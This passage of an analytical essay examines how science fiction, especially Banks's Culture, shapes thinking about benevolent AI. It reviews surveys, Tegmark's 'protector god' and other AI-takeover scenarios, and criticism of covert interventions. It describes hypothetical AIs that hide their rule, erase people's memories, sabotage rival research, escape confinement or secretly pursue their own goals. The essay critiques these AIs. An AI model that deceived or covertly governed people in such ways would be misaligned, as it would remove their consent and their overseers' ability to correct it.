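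Researchers may also judge their own reading more kindly than other people's. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, recounts an argument Jenny Kitzinger made in 2010 after interviewing scientists and policymakers. She argued that scientists treat dystopian fiction as a bad influence on the public and utopian fiction as a legitimate inspiration for experts, and that this lets them blame films for people's fears about technology and avoid discussing the fears themselves.

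Dillon's interviewees had some of this attitude. Many said they had to contend with stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* when they explained their work to the public, sometimes by pointing out how little the stories resemble the science. They also admitted that such stories sometimes influenced them. But a researcher who thinks that films mislead the public while novels broaden experts' minds will be slow to notice that a novel has misled him. This matters especially for the Culture, because its admirers tend to see it as the thoughtful alternative to *The Terminator*.

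Documents avoid the problem of memory because a letter or a marked page records what somebody thought at the time. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, built an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, and used it to describe how literature influenced his life and work. But few people leave papers like Simon's, and those who do are usually famous, so archives are little help in studying ordinary researchers.

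### Counting mentions in research papers

In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, for six spellings of "science fiction". Of the 5,812 papers from 1982 to 2017, 83 contained one of the spellings. Four researchers then read those 83 papers and excluded 31 that mentioned science fiction only trivially, such as a test of a video game with a science fiction setting.

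That left 52 papers, or 0.9 percent of the total. Only 21 of them, about one in every 280 of all the papers, named a particular work or author. Jordan and colleagues list Asimov, H. G. Wells and Bruce Sterling among the authors named, but don't mention Banks.

The 52 papers fell into five groups by subject. Sixteen were about design research, where people sometimes write fiction as a way of inventing products. Ten were about robots and AI, nine about the future of computing in society, nine about new ways to control computers, and eight about changes to the human body.

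Some of these papers used fiction much more seriously than others. In 2008 Elmqvist and three co-authors described a new way to navigate large images and said it was inspired by Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which ships travel by folding space. This is the third step of the scale, where fiction is the source of a concept. At the other extreme, several papers on robots open by remarking that machines once found only in science fiction are becoming real, a remark that could be cut without loss.

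A 2009 paper by Takayama, Groom and Nass on conflict between people and machines contrasts Asimov's Second Law, on obedience, with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that disobeys and kills members of its crew. Clarke wrote the film with Stanley Kubrick, so the paper also refers to his work, though HAL is very different from his Overlords. HAL does hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts who are awake, which comes close to covert guidance, but the paper focuses on HAL's disobedience.

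People mostly mention hostile machines. For a 2017 CHI paper, researchers interviewed 22 people who had attended a Go match between a human and a computer. When asked about AI, most of them described science fiction films, with examples including Skynet from *The Terminator*, HAL, and the machines of *The Matrix*. The machines in *The Matrix* rule in complete secrecy, but for their own benefit. Pintér says *Star Trek* is almost the only prominent mainstream utopia to set against all the dystopias.

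In 1992, a year before he published his paper on the Singularity, Vinge sat on a panel at CHI with other science fiction writers and interface researchers. They discussed how people would use computers in the future, focusing on interfaces as the cyberpunk writers imagined them. The record of the panel is one of the three papers that mention science fiction most often. His case shows that a count of mentions can identify contact between a writer and a research community without showing what ideas, if any, they exchanged.

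Interest seems to be growing, since 37 of the 52 papers date from 2010 or later. But Jordan and colleagues had not yet compared this with the number of papers CHI published each year, and the conference has grown a great deal. They also warned that their sorting was subjective and that they had not measured how much the four of them agreed.

The bigger weakness is that Jordan and colleagues' search missed any paper that named Asimov without also using the words "science fiction". They could have searched for titles instead, as Jordan had earlier done with *Star Trek*, but they noted that titles such as "Terminator" and "Avatar" can bring up hundreds of irrelevant papers. Searching for the Culture would be harder still, because "Culture", "Minds" and "Special Circumstances" are all ordinary English. "The Machines" has the same problem, though "Overlords" might work as a search term.

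Jordan and colleagues speculated that mentions of science fiction in print reflect only a fraction of its influence, and planned to interview researchers about why they cite it or decide not to. A scientific paper has to defend its method and results, and saying that the idea came from a novel helps with neither. So a low count of mentions is weak evidence that fiction has little influence, and the remarks about robots becoming real are also weak evidence that it has a lot.

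Jordan has since looked beyond a single conference. For his dissertation, *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, he searched IEEE Xplore, a large library of engineering and computing papers, found 1,647 that used the words "science fiction", and analysed a random 500 of them. *Charting Science Fiction in Computer Science Literature* (Jordan and Silva, 2022) also used a random sample of 500 papers. The random samples represent all the papers that mention science fiction, but they leave out researchers who read a great deal of it and never mention it.

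### Surveys of scientists

Astronomers have surveyed themselves about science fiction more thoroughly than AI researchers have. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, surveyed 239 people at Britain's National Astronomy Meeting and found that 93 percent liked or loved science fiction and 69 percent believed it had influenced their life or career choices. They answered by placing a sticker on a poster to show how much they liked the genre and how far it had influenced them. *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction* (2024), by an astronomer in France who repeated the survey with an online form, notes that some of the British answers lay beyond the ends of the scale.

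Asking people to put stickers on a public poster probably attracts enthusiasts, and people can see where their colleagues have put theirs. Even if the 69 percent is accurate, it covers only people who became astronomers, and plenty of others must have loved the same books and gone into law or teaching. Finding out whether science fiction draws people into astronomy would require comparing readers with similar people who didn't read it.

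Larger surveys can have low response rates. *The role of literary fiction in facilitating social science research* is based on a questionnaire sent to 13,784 social scientists at 25 universities, of whom 875, or about 6 percent, replied. Even if fiction had influenced everyone who replied, the share among all those contacted could be as low as 6 percent, so the replies are more useful as examples than as a measure of how common the influence is.

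No survey published since the start of 2025 seems to cover what fiction AI safety researchers read or whether it drew them to the field. These researchers matter most here because they write about guardian AIs. Dillon's interviewees included people who worked on networks, emotion and robots, and network designers have little reason to consider whether a superintelligence should rule in secret. The CHI papers are mostly about how people use computers.

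None of these researchers set out to ask about benevolent or covert AI. Dillon comes closest, because her interviewees named the Culture as a possible future, but they may have been thinking of the parties, the absence of money or the Minds. A more useful survey would ask AI safety researchers which of the three works they had read, and whether they read them before or after entering the field. It would also ask what the Machines, the Overlords and Special Circumstances hide from people, and whether a real AI should ever do the same. A respondent who remembered the comfort but had forgotten the deception would be the clearest sign that the stories had made a guardian AI look better than it is.

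## The hidden protector AI in lists of possible futures, and how people rank it

At least one survey, open to anyone, has asked people about a benevolent AI that hides. It accompanied *Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In the fifth chapter, Tegmark describes twelve forms the world might take in the ten thousand years after AI catches up with people. He calls the one with the hidden AI the "protector god".

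Tegmark groups the twelve scenarios by what happens to superintelligence. In five of them people live alongside it. In the libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god and zookeeper scenarios it is friendly enough to let them, and in the enslaved god scenario they hold it captive. In four others people don't freely build superintelligences, because of a watchful AI called the Gatekeeper, a human surveillance state ("1984"), a deliberate return to medieval farming ("reversion"), or a lack of incentive in an "egalitarian utopia" without property. In the remaining three humanity dies out, and AIs replace it as conquerors or descendants, or nothing does. Tegmark says the list isn't complete and many of the scenarios are thin on details.

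### An AI that people doubt exists

Tegmark defines the protector god as an "essentially omniscient and omnipotent" AI that maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists.

The AI watches everything people do and makes small adjustments. Tegmark suggests that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could stop an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would put down to luck, or give them ideas for useful inventions while they slept. He explains its purpose using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which starts with food and safety. An AI that rules openly can satisfy these basic needs perfectly, while the protector god aims to give people a sense that their lives have meaning.

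The protector god scenario looks like an answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that the citizens of Banks's Culture know the Minds don't need them. People under a protector god don't know they aren't needed, so they go on striving. But they are no more necessary than the Culture's citizens, and the AI has only hidden this from them.

Hidden rescues would also give people false confidence in their safeguards. Later in the chapter, Tegmark lists computer faults, navigation errors and other mishaps that have nearly started nuclear wars. He calculates that even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would make an accidental war almost certain (about 99.995 percent) over 10,000 years. If a protector god secretly prevented every such war, people would have little reason to fix their safeguards, and would be in great danger if the AI ever failed.

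Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes how such an AI might come to power. It opens with a short story about the Omega Team, idealistic employees of an AI company who build a superintelligence named Prometheus, hide it behind invented online workers and fake film studios, and end up taking over the world. In one continuation, they hand control to Prometheus, which eventually goes into hiding and erases everyone's knowledge that it exists. Roger Clarke had similarly reasoned that Asimov's Laws would let a mind-altering robot make anyone who discovered its powers forget them.

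The erasure makes consent very difficult. Even if humanity debated the idea openly and voted for a protector god, the AI could hide only by removing the memory and the records of the vote. Later generations would live under a decision they couldn't look up, and so couldn't reconsider.

### Tegmark's objections

Tegmark raises three objections to the scenario. Some religious people may dislike an AI that tries to outdo their god in goodness, or that interferes with a divine plan in which people do good only by personal choice. The AI also allows some preventable suffering, because preventing all of it would reveal the AI's existence. People get much worse technology than the AI has invented, since they can use only what they can reinvent and understand with its hints. The AI may even slow human progress to keep its own technology far enough ahead to stay undetected.

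Tegmark compares the second problem to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and the British codebreakers know of coming submarine attacks but act on only some of the warnings, so that the Germans won't guess their secret. The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the codebreakers were hiding something from an enemy during a war, and could expect the secret to save more lives than would be lost by keeping it. The protector god hides permanently from the people it protects, so that they will feel better about their lives. Tegmark justifies this by saying that perceived freedom makes people happier overall. A parent whose child has died of a disease that the AI could cure might want to see that calculation, but wouldn't know that the AI exists.

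In his objections to the protector god, Tegmark doesn't mention that the AI deceives everyone about who governs them, or that nobody could notice if its idea of happiness were wrong. He does raise the danger of deception in another scenario, "descendants", in which people raise lovable robot children who will inherit the world. He asks how anyone could be sure that the robots aren't "merely tricking us" and putting off their real plans until the last humans have died happy. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to the protector god, because the robots' parents at least know which machines might be deceiving them.

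### The other powerful AIs

The table compares the protector god with four other scenarios. Tegmark doesn't answer each question directly, so some entries are inferences from his descriptions.

| Scenario | What the AI controls | Do people know of it? | Can they refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Potentially everything, through small interventions that people don't notice | Many doubt that it exists | No, because they don't know there is anything to refuse |
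| Benevolent dictator | The economy, the law and all punishment | Everybody does | They can't refuse its rule, but can choose which sector to live in |
| Gatekeeper | Only attempts to build another superintelligence | Perhaps, though they may not notice what it does | Not on this one matter, but they run everything else |
| Zookeeper | Everything, including the humans' living conditions | Yes, and they feel like zoo animals | No |
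| Enslaved god | Nothing directly, while its human controllers keep it confined | The controllers do, but the public may not | The controllers can, but everyone else depends on them |

The benevolent dictator rules openly. Everyone wears a bracelet that can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, such as art, religion, parties or wildlife, and provides free travel between them. Some rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add its own. Anyone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. Tegmark says most people approve, but those who want more say over their society keep quiet because they think a challenge would be suicidal. That makes it hard to know how many really approve.

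His other worry about the dictator is that people would be bored. The AI has already made every discovery and supplies anything they ask for, so nothing they attempt is a real challenge. The protector god avoids this only by hiding that people's challenges aren't entirely real.

The Gatekeeper is less famous than the protector god, but it also guides people covertly. It starts by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers still try to build a superintelligence, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase their progress from their memories. Tegmark presents this as the least disruptive method. It is gentler than the method of Asimov's Machines in that nobody need lose a job, but the Machines' victims keep their memories and can complain. The Gatekeeper doesn't care what else people do, and would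 not stop them from causing great suffering or even going extinct.

A zookeeper AI keeps some humans as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas. Tegmark also describes a friendly AI that reaches this outcome because its designers tell it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It does so with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for something else. A guardian AI can therefore become a zookeeper rather than a protector even when its designers mean well and it obeys them.

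In the enslaved god scenario, much of the danger comes from the people who control the AI. They could use it to abolish disease and poverty or to make everyone else their servants. Even good controllers would need institutions that could resist corruption and bad successors for thousands of years, and Tegmark points out that people have never designed any. The AI might also escape, or suffer in captivity if it were conscious.

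### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom had already sorted superintelligent AIs differently in *Superintelligence* (2014), by how they take instructions. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-term goals.

An oracle is the easiest type to confine, but it gives whoever asks the questions enormous power, with little to protect them from using it foolishly. A sovereign can't do its job while confined, so its makers have to get its goals right the first time. The advantage is that they can't hijack it for their own purposes once it is running.

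In Bostrom's scheme, Tegmark's enslaved god is an oracle or a genie, and his other four AIs are sovereigns. The protector god is in the same category as the benevolent dictator because the scheme doesn't depend on whether people know that the AI is in charge. People might also not know which type of AI they have. Asimov's Machines, for example, look like oracles but govern the world through their answers. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only when they agree, but this would probably not have exposed the Machines, because the same First Law guides them all.

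*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells one story with two endings instead of giving a list. In one ending, people trust AI systems that are secretly pursuing their own goals. The systems bring prosperity and help make peace between the United States and China, then kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a small committee controls AIs that really are obedient, a version of the enslaved god. Neither ending has a benevolent AI that rules in secret. The first comes closest because, as in *Childhood's End*, people know who the powerful newcomers are but not what they want.

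### Which stories the lists cite

Bostrom took the names "oracle" and "genie" from myth and folklore. In *Superintelligence* he also discusses Asimov's Three Laws, a well-known attempt to control a machine with explicit rules, and shows how hard such rules are to write.

Tegmark uses much more fiction. His egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which robots make everything and nobody owns designs or needs to earn money. The novel's influence is at the third step of the scale, the source of a concept. He explains boredom under the dictator with a Julian Barnes novel in which a man in heaven gets whatever he wants for so long that he asks for annihilation. For the protector god, besides *The Imitation Game*, he mentions the film *Transcendence*, in which tiny machines spread until they are part of the natural world, to show how an AI could hide. He could have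 made both points without the films.

Tegmark mentions Asimov in the chapter only for the Foundation books, as an example of a plan to shorten a dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000. He doesn't mention that this plan also depends on steering people without letting them know the details. He doesn't cite "The Evitable Conflict", the obvious precedent for his protector god, or anything by Banks or Arthur C. Clarke.

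Tegmark credits other people with ideas for guardians. The physicist Anthony Aguirre first suggested the Gatekeeper to him, and he says that the protector god is similar to Goertzel's AI Nanny "except for the hiding". That understates the difference, because the Nanny would have to hand over power within 200 years and the protector god has no deadline. Still, the credits suggest that Tegmark got the hidden guardian in *Life 3.0* from other researchers or by changing one feature of Goertzel's proposal. They give no sign that it came from Asimov, Clarke or Banks, though he may have read all three.

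### Fourteen thousand volunteers

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to respond to a questionnaire connected with the book. It appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The questions included when, if ever, AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks, whether respondents wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Under the heading "The Ideal Society?", respondents said which of the twelve scenarios they preferred.

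The institute published the ranking as a chart, without describing it in words, and said it would update the results regularly. The order therefore reflects the answers received by a given date.

More answers would not make the chart much more informative about the public. If the 14,866 respondents had been a random sample, any percentage would be accurate to within about 0.8 points. But they had come across the book or the institute's website and chosen to take part. People who find the subject silly or repellent would be less likely to respond, and adding more volunteers would not correct for that.

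Tegmark also encouraged readers to note their answers before reading the chapter and to return afterwards to see whether they had changed their minds. The total may therefore include both people who had read his objections to the protector god and people who had seen only its name and a one-sentence description. If the institute could separate the two groups, it could check whether the objections affected people's answers, although those who finish a chapter may differ in other ways from those who don't.

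Offering twelve scenarios could also split the vote. If each person picks one favourite, supporters of a benevolent ruling AI would divide between the dictator and the protector god, and either might finish behind a less popular idea with no close rival. The separate question about control could help with this. Someone who says humans should be in control and also picks the protector god has either misunderstood the scenario or decided that the feeling of control is enough.

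Tegmark informally asked his friends and colleagues which scenario they preferred and found "no consensus whatsoever." People who liked a scenario also tended to be bothered by something in it.

Polls of the wider public have asked about more limited kinds of AI rule. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. It reported that 51 percent of Europeans were in favour, including 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent in Britain were against. In China 75 percent were in favour, and in the United States 60 percent were opposed. The sample of 2,769 averages about 250 people per country, so even with random sampling a national figure could easily be off by six points. The question also described an AI sitting openly in a parliament alongside people, and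 some respondents may have favoured it because they were tired of their politicians.

In a different poll, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, with oversight like that for medicines. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so the wording of its questions is worth checking. People could support inspecting AI companies and still accept rule by a benevolent AI, but inspectors would struggle to oversee an AI that made people forget it existed.

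### What a label leaves out

The survey page sent people who wanted a quick description of the scenarios to Conn (2017), *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, which describes most of them in a single sentence, much as Tegmark's own table does. The summary is less critical of the protector god than of some other scenarios. Conn writes that the Gatekeeper stops technological progress forever, that the enslaved god's controllers may use it for good or bad, and that humans under the zookeeper lament their fate. For the protector god, Conn describes maximum happiness and mentions no cost except perhaps the hiding itself, leaving out the preventable suffering, the held-back technology and the erased memories.

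Tegmark's names for these scenarios also aren't neutral. "God" suggests goodness and "dictator" suggests cruelty, but his dictator tells people what it is doing and his protector god doesn't. "Secret dictator" would be an equally accurate name for the protector god. Pollsters could test how much the name matters by showing a random sample the same description, with one name for half the respondents and the other name for the rest.

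A short label can also make several separate choices look like one. The protector god has unlimited power, wants people to be happy, intervenes sparingly and hides. Designers could change any of these traits without changing the others. Two options for each would give sixteen possible AIs, and several might suit people better than the one Tegmark named. For example, an AI could intervene just as sparingly but tell everyone it existed and publish a yearly list of its interventions. Tegmark comes close to this when he mentions the AI Nanny, but he doesn't make it one of his twelve scenarios. Someone who wants a guardian that mostly leaves people alone is therefore likely to choose the hidden one, even if they dislike the hiding.

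In Tegmark's defence, he wanted to start a conversation, and people need names for the scenarios they argue about. Naming both the dictator and the protector god lets readers see that a benevolent AI can satisfy people's needs without giving them a sense of purpose. He also warned that the list was incomplete and described drawbacks of nearly every scenario. But people repeat names and one-sentence summaries more easily than a whole chapter, and psychologists have found that people can judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that must be at least as likely. An essay or talk that mentions "the protector god scenario" may leave its audience thinking that experts have identified a definite kind of future, although Tegmark offered a rough sketch and asked his readers whether they liked it.

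## What critics find in the Culture's secret interventions

Banks had a whole series in which to show secret interventions going wrong, so critics can ask who orders them and who is harmed by the mistakes. Tegmark's protector god scenario is only a few pages long, too short to examine in this way.

Special Circumstances belongs to Contact, the branch of the Culture that studies other civilisations and conducts ordinary diplomacy. Special Circumstances agents sometimes nudge people towards a fairer government and sometimes arrange a coup or a civil war. The Federation in *Star Trek* has a Prime Directive that forbids interference in less advanced civilisations, but Banks's rule for the Culture, which Norman quotes, was "when in doubt, intervene."

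In a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that Boucher and McAvan quote, Banks describes the air of secrecy around Special Circumstances "in a society that virtually worshipped openness", and hints at shameful deeds. He adds that no other part of the Culture represents its beliefs more exactly or resembles its everyday life less.

### The soldier who doesn't know which side should win

*Use of Weapons* (1990) follows Cheradenine Zakalwe, a mercenary born outside the Culture who fights in other people's wars on its behalf. His handler, Diziet Sma, sends him to bring a retired politician back into public life because Special Circumstances believes the man could prevent a war across a cluster of star systems. The Minds decide which result they want, and Sma tells Zakalwe only what he needs to know, which doesn't always include which side should win. In one war, his employers don't tell him that they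 want his army to lose until he has commanded it so well that it might win.

Zakalwe's soldiers die for a cause that the Culture has already given up on. He suffers too, but the Culture looks after him, and grows him a new body when an enemy cuts off his head. He is also deceiving the Culture. At the end of the book, Sma, who has employed him for years, learns that he is really a man who murdered the real Zakalwe's sister, made a chair from her bones and sent it to her brother, the commander of the opposing army. He later took the brother's name.

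Banks gives Sma a modest defence of her work. When Zakalwe asks whether Special Circumstances might be on the wrong side, she answers that they think they are right and "even think we can prove it, but we can never be sure". She compares their missions to black holes, where the normal laws break down. Zakalwe says some people might call this a good excuse for bad behaviour. Sma admits that it may be one, but says that at least the Culture needs an excuse. Alan Jacobs quotes the exchange in The New Atlantis and scoffs at it as the liberal conscience soothing itself. Sma has a better point than he allows, because people who feel they need an excuse may still notice when they have a bad one. But the people whose lives the Culture interferes with never hear the excuse, so only the Culture can judge it.

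### The war that the Minds did not foresee

*Look to Windward* (2000) is about an intervention that has already failed. Contact secretly observed the Chelgrians, and its Minds decided that a strict caste system was blocking their development. Contact covertly created a movement for equality, which led to a civil war that killed billions. The Culture then admitted what it had done, so the Chelgrians, unlike the people of Azad in *The Player of Games*, know that the Culture was responsible.

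Some of them want revenge. They send Quilan, a soldier who lost his wife in the war, to attack one of the Culture's Orbitals and kill as many people there as the war killed. Billions of citizens who had no say in the intervention are nearly killed in retaliation. The Mind that runs the Orbital has known about the plot for some time and prevents the massacre. After arranging for a successor, it chooses to die, and Quilan dies with it.

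Jacobs wonders why such clever Minds didn't foresee the war. He can think of only two answers, that Banks was careless or that a Mind able to manage the daily affairs of thirty billion people still can't predict what people will do in a conflict. If the second is right, he suggests, the Minds mostly have power over those who already speak their language and use their drugs. A guardian AI that set out to reform strangers might have the same weakness, and secrecy would make it worse. The Minds could not ask the Chelgrians how they would react to losing their castes without revealing their involvement.

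Jacobs finds the end of the novel more disturbing. A Culture machine disguised as a Chelgrian woman tracks down a killer who worked for the plotters and tortures him to death, and Banks doesn't explain why. The Culture may want to deter others from attacking it, but Jacobs points out that no one else is there to see it or learn how the victim died. He asks whether something has gone wrong in Special Circumstances, and what would happen if a Mind turned sadistic.

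### Minds that lie to other Minds

In *Excession* (1996), the Minds do the plotting themselves. A black sphere from a far more advanced civilisation appears in space, and nobody can work out what it is. A small group of Minds sees a chance to tempt the Affront, an aggressive species that enjoys cruelty, into a war it will lose, so that the Culture can reform it. As bait, a ship in the conspiracy hands the Affront a hidden store of Culture warships.

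The Culture's citizens voted on whether to fight the Idirans, but nobody asks them about this war. The conspirators deceive the Affront and most other Minds as well. One of the first to die is a recluse who chose to live alone beside the stored warships. Other Minds then discover the plot, and the war ends almost as soon as it begins, largely because one ship has spent years secretly building its own fleet.

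Chris Brown, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, thinks *The Hydrogen Sonata* is the best of the Culture novels. In *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), he credits its Minds with "a decidedly un-human commitment to honesty". This seems generous, since the plot depends on Minds lying to one another.

Banks gives his verdict in the epilogue, the sphere's own log, which says the reaction to its arrival showed "a fundamental unreadiness" for what it had come to offer. Horová thinks this undermines the Culture's status as the high point of social and technological evolution. Boucher and McAvan add that the sphere protects itself and leaves without trying to improve anyone, unlike the Culture in its dealings with the Affront.

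### The charge of benevolent imperialism

According to Norman, Brown's earlier article "'Special Circumstances': Intervention by a Liberal Utopia" accepts that the Culture's missions resemble Western military interventions. But it concludes that the Culture is what Banks thought the West could become if nobody were short of anything, rather than the West itself. In his 2012 review, Brown compared the missions to humanitarian intervention and the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other countries may act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. He also noted that the Culture "is pretty sure it knows best" and that its agents are practically invulnerable among less advanced peoples.

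Comparing the Culture's interventions to the Responsibility to Protect flatters the Culture in one respect. Governments that invoke the doctrine have to argue for it in public, usually at the United Nations, and their voters can see the casualties. Special Circumstances faces neither constraint. The CIA is a closer comparison, and Schiller's *The Culture War*, an essay from around 2021 on Banks's billionaire fans, says that Special Circumstances' work may strike readers as "CIA-like".

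Jacobs makes the harshest comparison, calling the Culture "neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale" because it spreads its way of life by force, much as George W. Bush's administration tried to spread democracy. Jacobs knows that Banks despised Bush but sees no contradiction in Banks's position, since Bush was not a Mind and the American model of democracy is not the Culture's. Banks is therefore relying entirely on the Minds' judgement, which fails badly in the Chelgrian war.

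Banks answered, as he had to Roberts, that the Culture can prove statistically that it does good. He also said this to David Smith, in an interview Norman quotes. But a high success rate would not be enough. If ninety-nine interventions in a hundred each save 40 million lives and the hundredth starts a war that kills four billion people, the successes save 3.96 billion, so the policy kills more people than it saves.

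The Culture would also have to know what would have happened if it had stayed away. It can estimate this only from worlds it leaves alone, such as Earth, where people go on suffering. The Minds may have done all this work honestly, but they keep the figures, and the people whose deaths they count can't check the calculation because they don't know it exists.

### Is the Culture an empire?

Other critics object that the Culture reduces the galaxy's variety. Norman reports Sherryl Vint's warning that utopias risk imperialism because they want to convert others. Patricia Kerslake thinks the Culture could absorb its rivals without force, because they would find it so attractive that they gave up their own identities. Mendlesohn (2005), in *The Dialectic of Decadence and Utopia in Iain M. Banks's Culture Novels*, wrote that the Culture "has become McDonaldsised". The sociologist George Ritzer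 had used the term for the spread of the fast-food industry's methods through the rest of society. Indrajit Patra published a postcolonial reading of eight of the novels in 2020. Postcolonial criticism studies how powerful societies rule others and justify it.

Banks rejected the word "empire" for the Culture. He told Smith that anyone who stretched the word that far might as well call the Culture an agrarian commune. Empires take over other peoples and exploit them, he said, while the Culture tries to free them and doesn't want to turn everyone into a copy of itself. Norman agrees, pointing out that the Culture has no central territory and didn't annex the Idirans after defeating them. A few Idirans joined the Culture, while many others went into exile or set up independent habitats, though the Culture monitored them.

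Norman's second example works less well. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), Culture ships investigate a claim that the holy book of the Gzilt, a civilisation about to Sublime, is a fake. Norman says the Culture tells the Gzilt the truth and then leaves them to carry on. In the novel, the ships confirm the claim but keep quiet, so the Gzilt Sublime without knowing. The Culture gains no territory in either version, but in the novel it decides what an entire people may know about their own religion.

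In *Why the Culture Wins* (Sci Phi Journal, 2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath praises Banks for imagining how technology would change society itself. He complains that much science fiction gives future societies political problems from the distant past, such as the fall of Rome in Asimov's Foundation books. If Heath is right, "empire" may be the wrong word for the Culture, because historical empires wanted land, labour or taxes, and the Culture needs none of them. A guardian AI might not need them either, so showing that it exploits nobody would not settle whether it should steer people in secret.

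Jacobs also questions the Culture's motives. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks the Culture depends on other people's troubles, and he concludes that "Utopia requires enemies." Banks came close to agreeing when he told Smith that working for Contact lets the Culture's people "feel good about themselves". Binder (2020) argues in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* that liberal societies are built around ideas they hold sacred, which can inspire an almost religious devotion. This may help explain why the Culture, which has no religion, keeps sending out what amount to missionaries. People who need to help others to feel useful are poorly placed to judge whether their help is wanted.

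### Ambivalence as a defence

Many critics think Banks meant readers to feel uneasy. In *A Political History of the Future* (2018), Abigail Nussbaum writes that it can be hard to tell whether he wants us to approve of the Culture or be horrified by it. Paul Kincaid, whom Horová quotes, finds more of this ambiguity in *The Player of Games* than in the first novel. Simone Caroti, who wrote a critical introduction to the series, sees in the Culture an egalitarian alternative to the bleak futures of cyberpunk, but also thinks that making life so safe has made it pointless. In *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, a scholar at the University of Belgrade calls the choice between utopia and empire a false dilemma, because the Culture is both and neither.

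In *Inversions* (1998), Banks treats both sides of the argument over intervention unusually fairly. Two friends from an advanced society, evidently the Culture, disagree about whether to interfere with less advanced peoples, and each goes to live in a roughly medieval land. One becomes a king's doctor and encourages him to make reforms. The other works as a ruler's bodyguard and mostly leaves politics alone. The local narrators never find out who the strangers are, so readers see covert guidance from the perspective of those who receive it. Norman uses the novel to question Vint's view that the Culture polices the universe.

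Banks's ambivalence is a good defence of him as a novelist, but it doesn't justify Special Circumstances. Readers who miss it and remember the parties and the funny ship names may conclude that Banks thought the Culture's interventions were justified, and his interviews would support that impression.

### An excuse for harm now

Boucher and McAvan think technology leaders have read the books this way and that this reading suits them. They begin with a belief they find throughout Silicon Valley, that AI will bring upheaval first and abundance later. In some forecasts they cite, 30 to 40 percent of white-collar workers lose their jobs within a decade. Boucher and McAvan doubt that AI will permanently replace so many people, but they expect it to make intellectual work much cheaper.

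They then argue that the philosophy popular with these leaders makes present suffering look trivial. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold as many as 10^58 digital lives, and the people alive today, about 10^10, are one part in 10^48 of that. This arithmetic supports Boucher and McAvan's argument less than they suggest. It treats a present life as equal to a future one, and it supports caution at least as well as haste. If so many lives depend on getting superintelligence right, waiting a few decades to make it safer would be a very small loss by comparison.

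The Culture serves as an attractive picture of what the upheaval is for. Boucher and McAvan call this society an "imaginary resolution of real contradictions", a phrase that draws on the critic Fredric Jameson, who studied how stories settle conflicts that a society can't settle in practice. In their view, Special Circumstances supplies the excuse for the upheaval, because its agents do "evil to cause good". They compare Special Circumstances to the "state of exception" described by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever can decide that an emergency justifies suspending the law. By analogy, technology leaders could claim that the approach of superintelligence justifies setting aside ordinary objections to what their companies do.

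Boucher and McAvan don't claim that the novels caused any of this. They see the books as ready-made images that people use to justify plans they already have. They write that science fiction's influence isn't "strictly determinative", that theirs is neither the only nor the most common reading of Banks, and that technology leaders will probably lose interest in him. Their view makes the Culture an illustration on the four-step scale, but parts of their argument suggest a stronger influence, such as the claim that Special Circumstances is central to how these readers understand the series.

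### What would show that readers took this lesson

Boucher and McAvan cite no technology leader who defends a particular harm by pointing to Special Circumstances, either publicly or in private messages. That would be the best evidence for the claim that Special Circumstances is central to how these leaders read the Culture. The public remarks they quote praise the Culture in general terms without mentioning Special Circumstances, and Amodei leaves it out when he retells one of the novels. These omissions are a problem for the claim, though someone who wanted to use the reasoning of Special Circumstances might well prefer not to name it.

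Their closest evidence is the name of Musk's family office, Excession, which is also the title of a Culture novel. They suggest that Musk sees himself as the novel's superior intellect, manipulating everyone for a goal that only he can see. But they also point out that the sphere in the novel is the one power that refuses to manipulate anyone. Musk may have missed this, or he may have just liked the word.

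Comparing leaders who love Banks with similar leaders who don't would also help. If the novels matter, the first group should accept present harm more readily. Boucher and McAvan report that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen prefer other writers, including J. R. R. Tolkien, but place them in the same movement as Banks's admirers. The most chilling quotations in their work come from the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote of unskilled workers whom society is "politically unwilling to kill and sell as organ meat", but they quote nothing by him about Banks. If people reach the same conclusions without the novels, the novels probably aren't needed to explain those conclusions.

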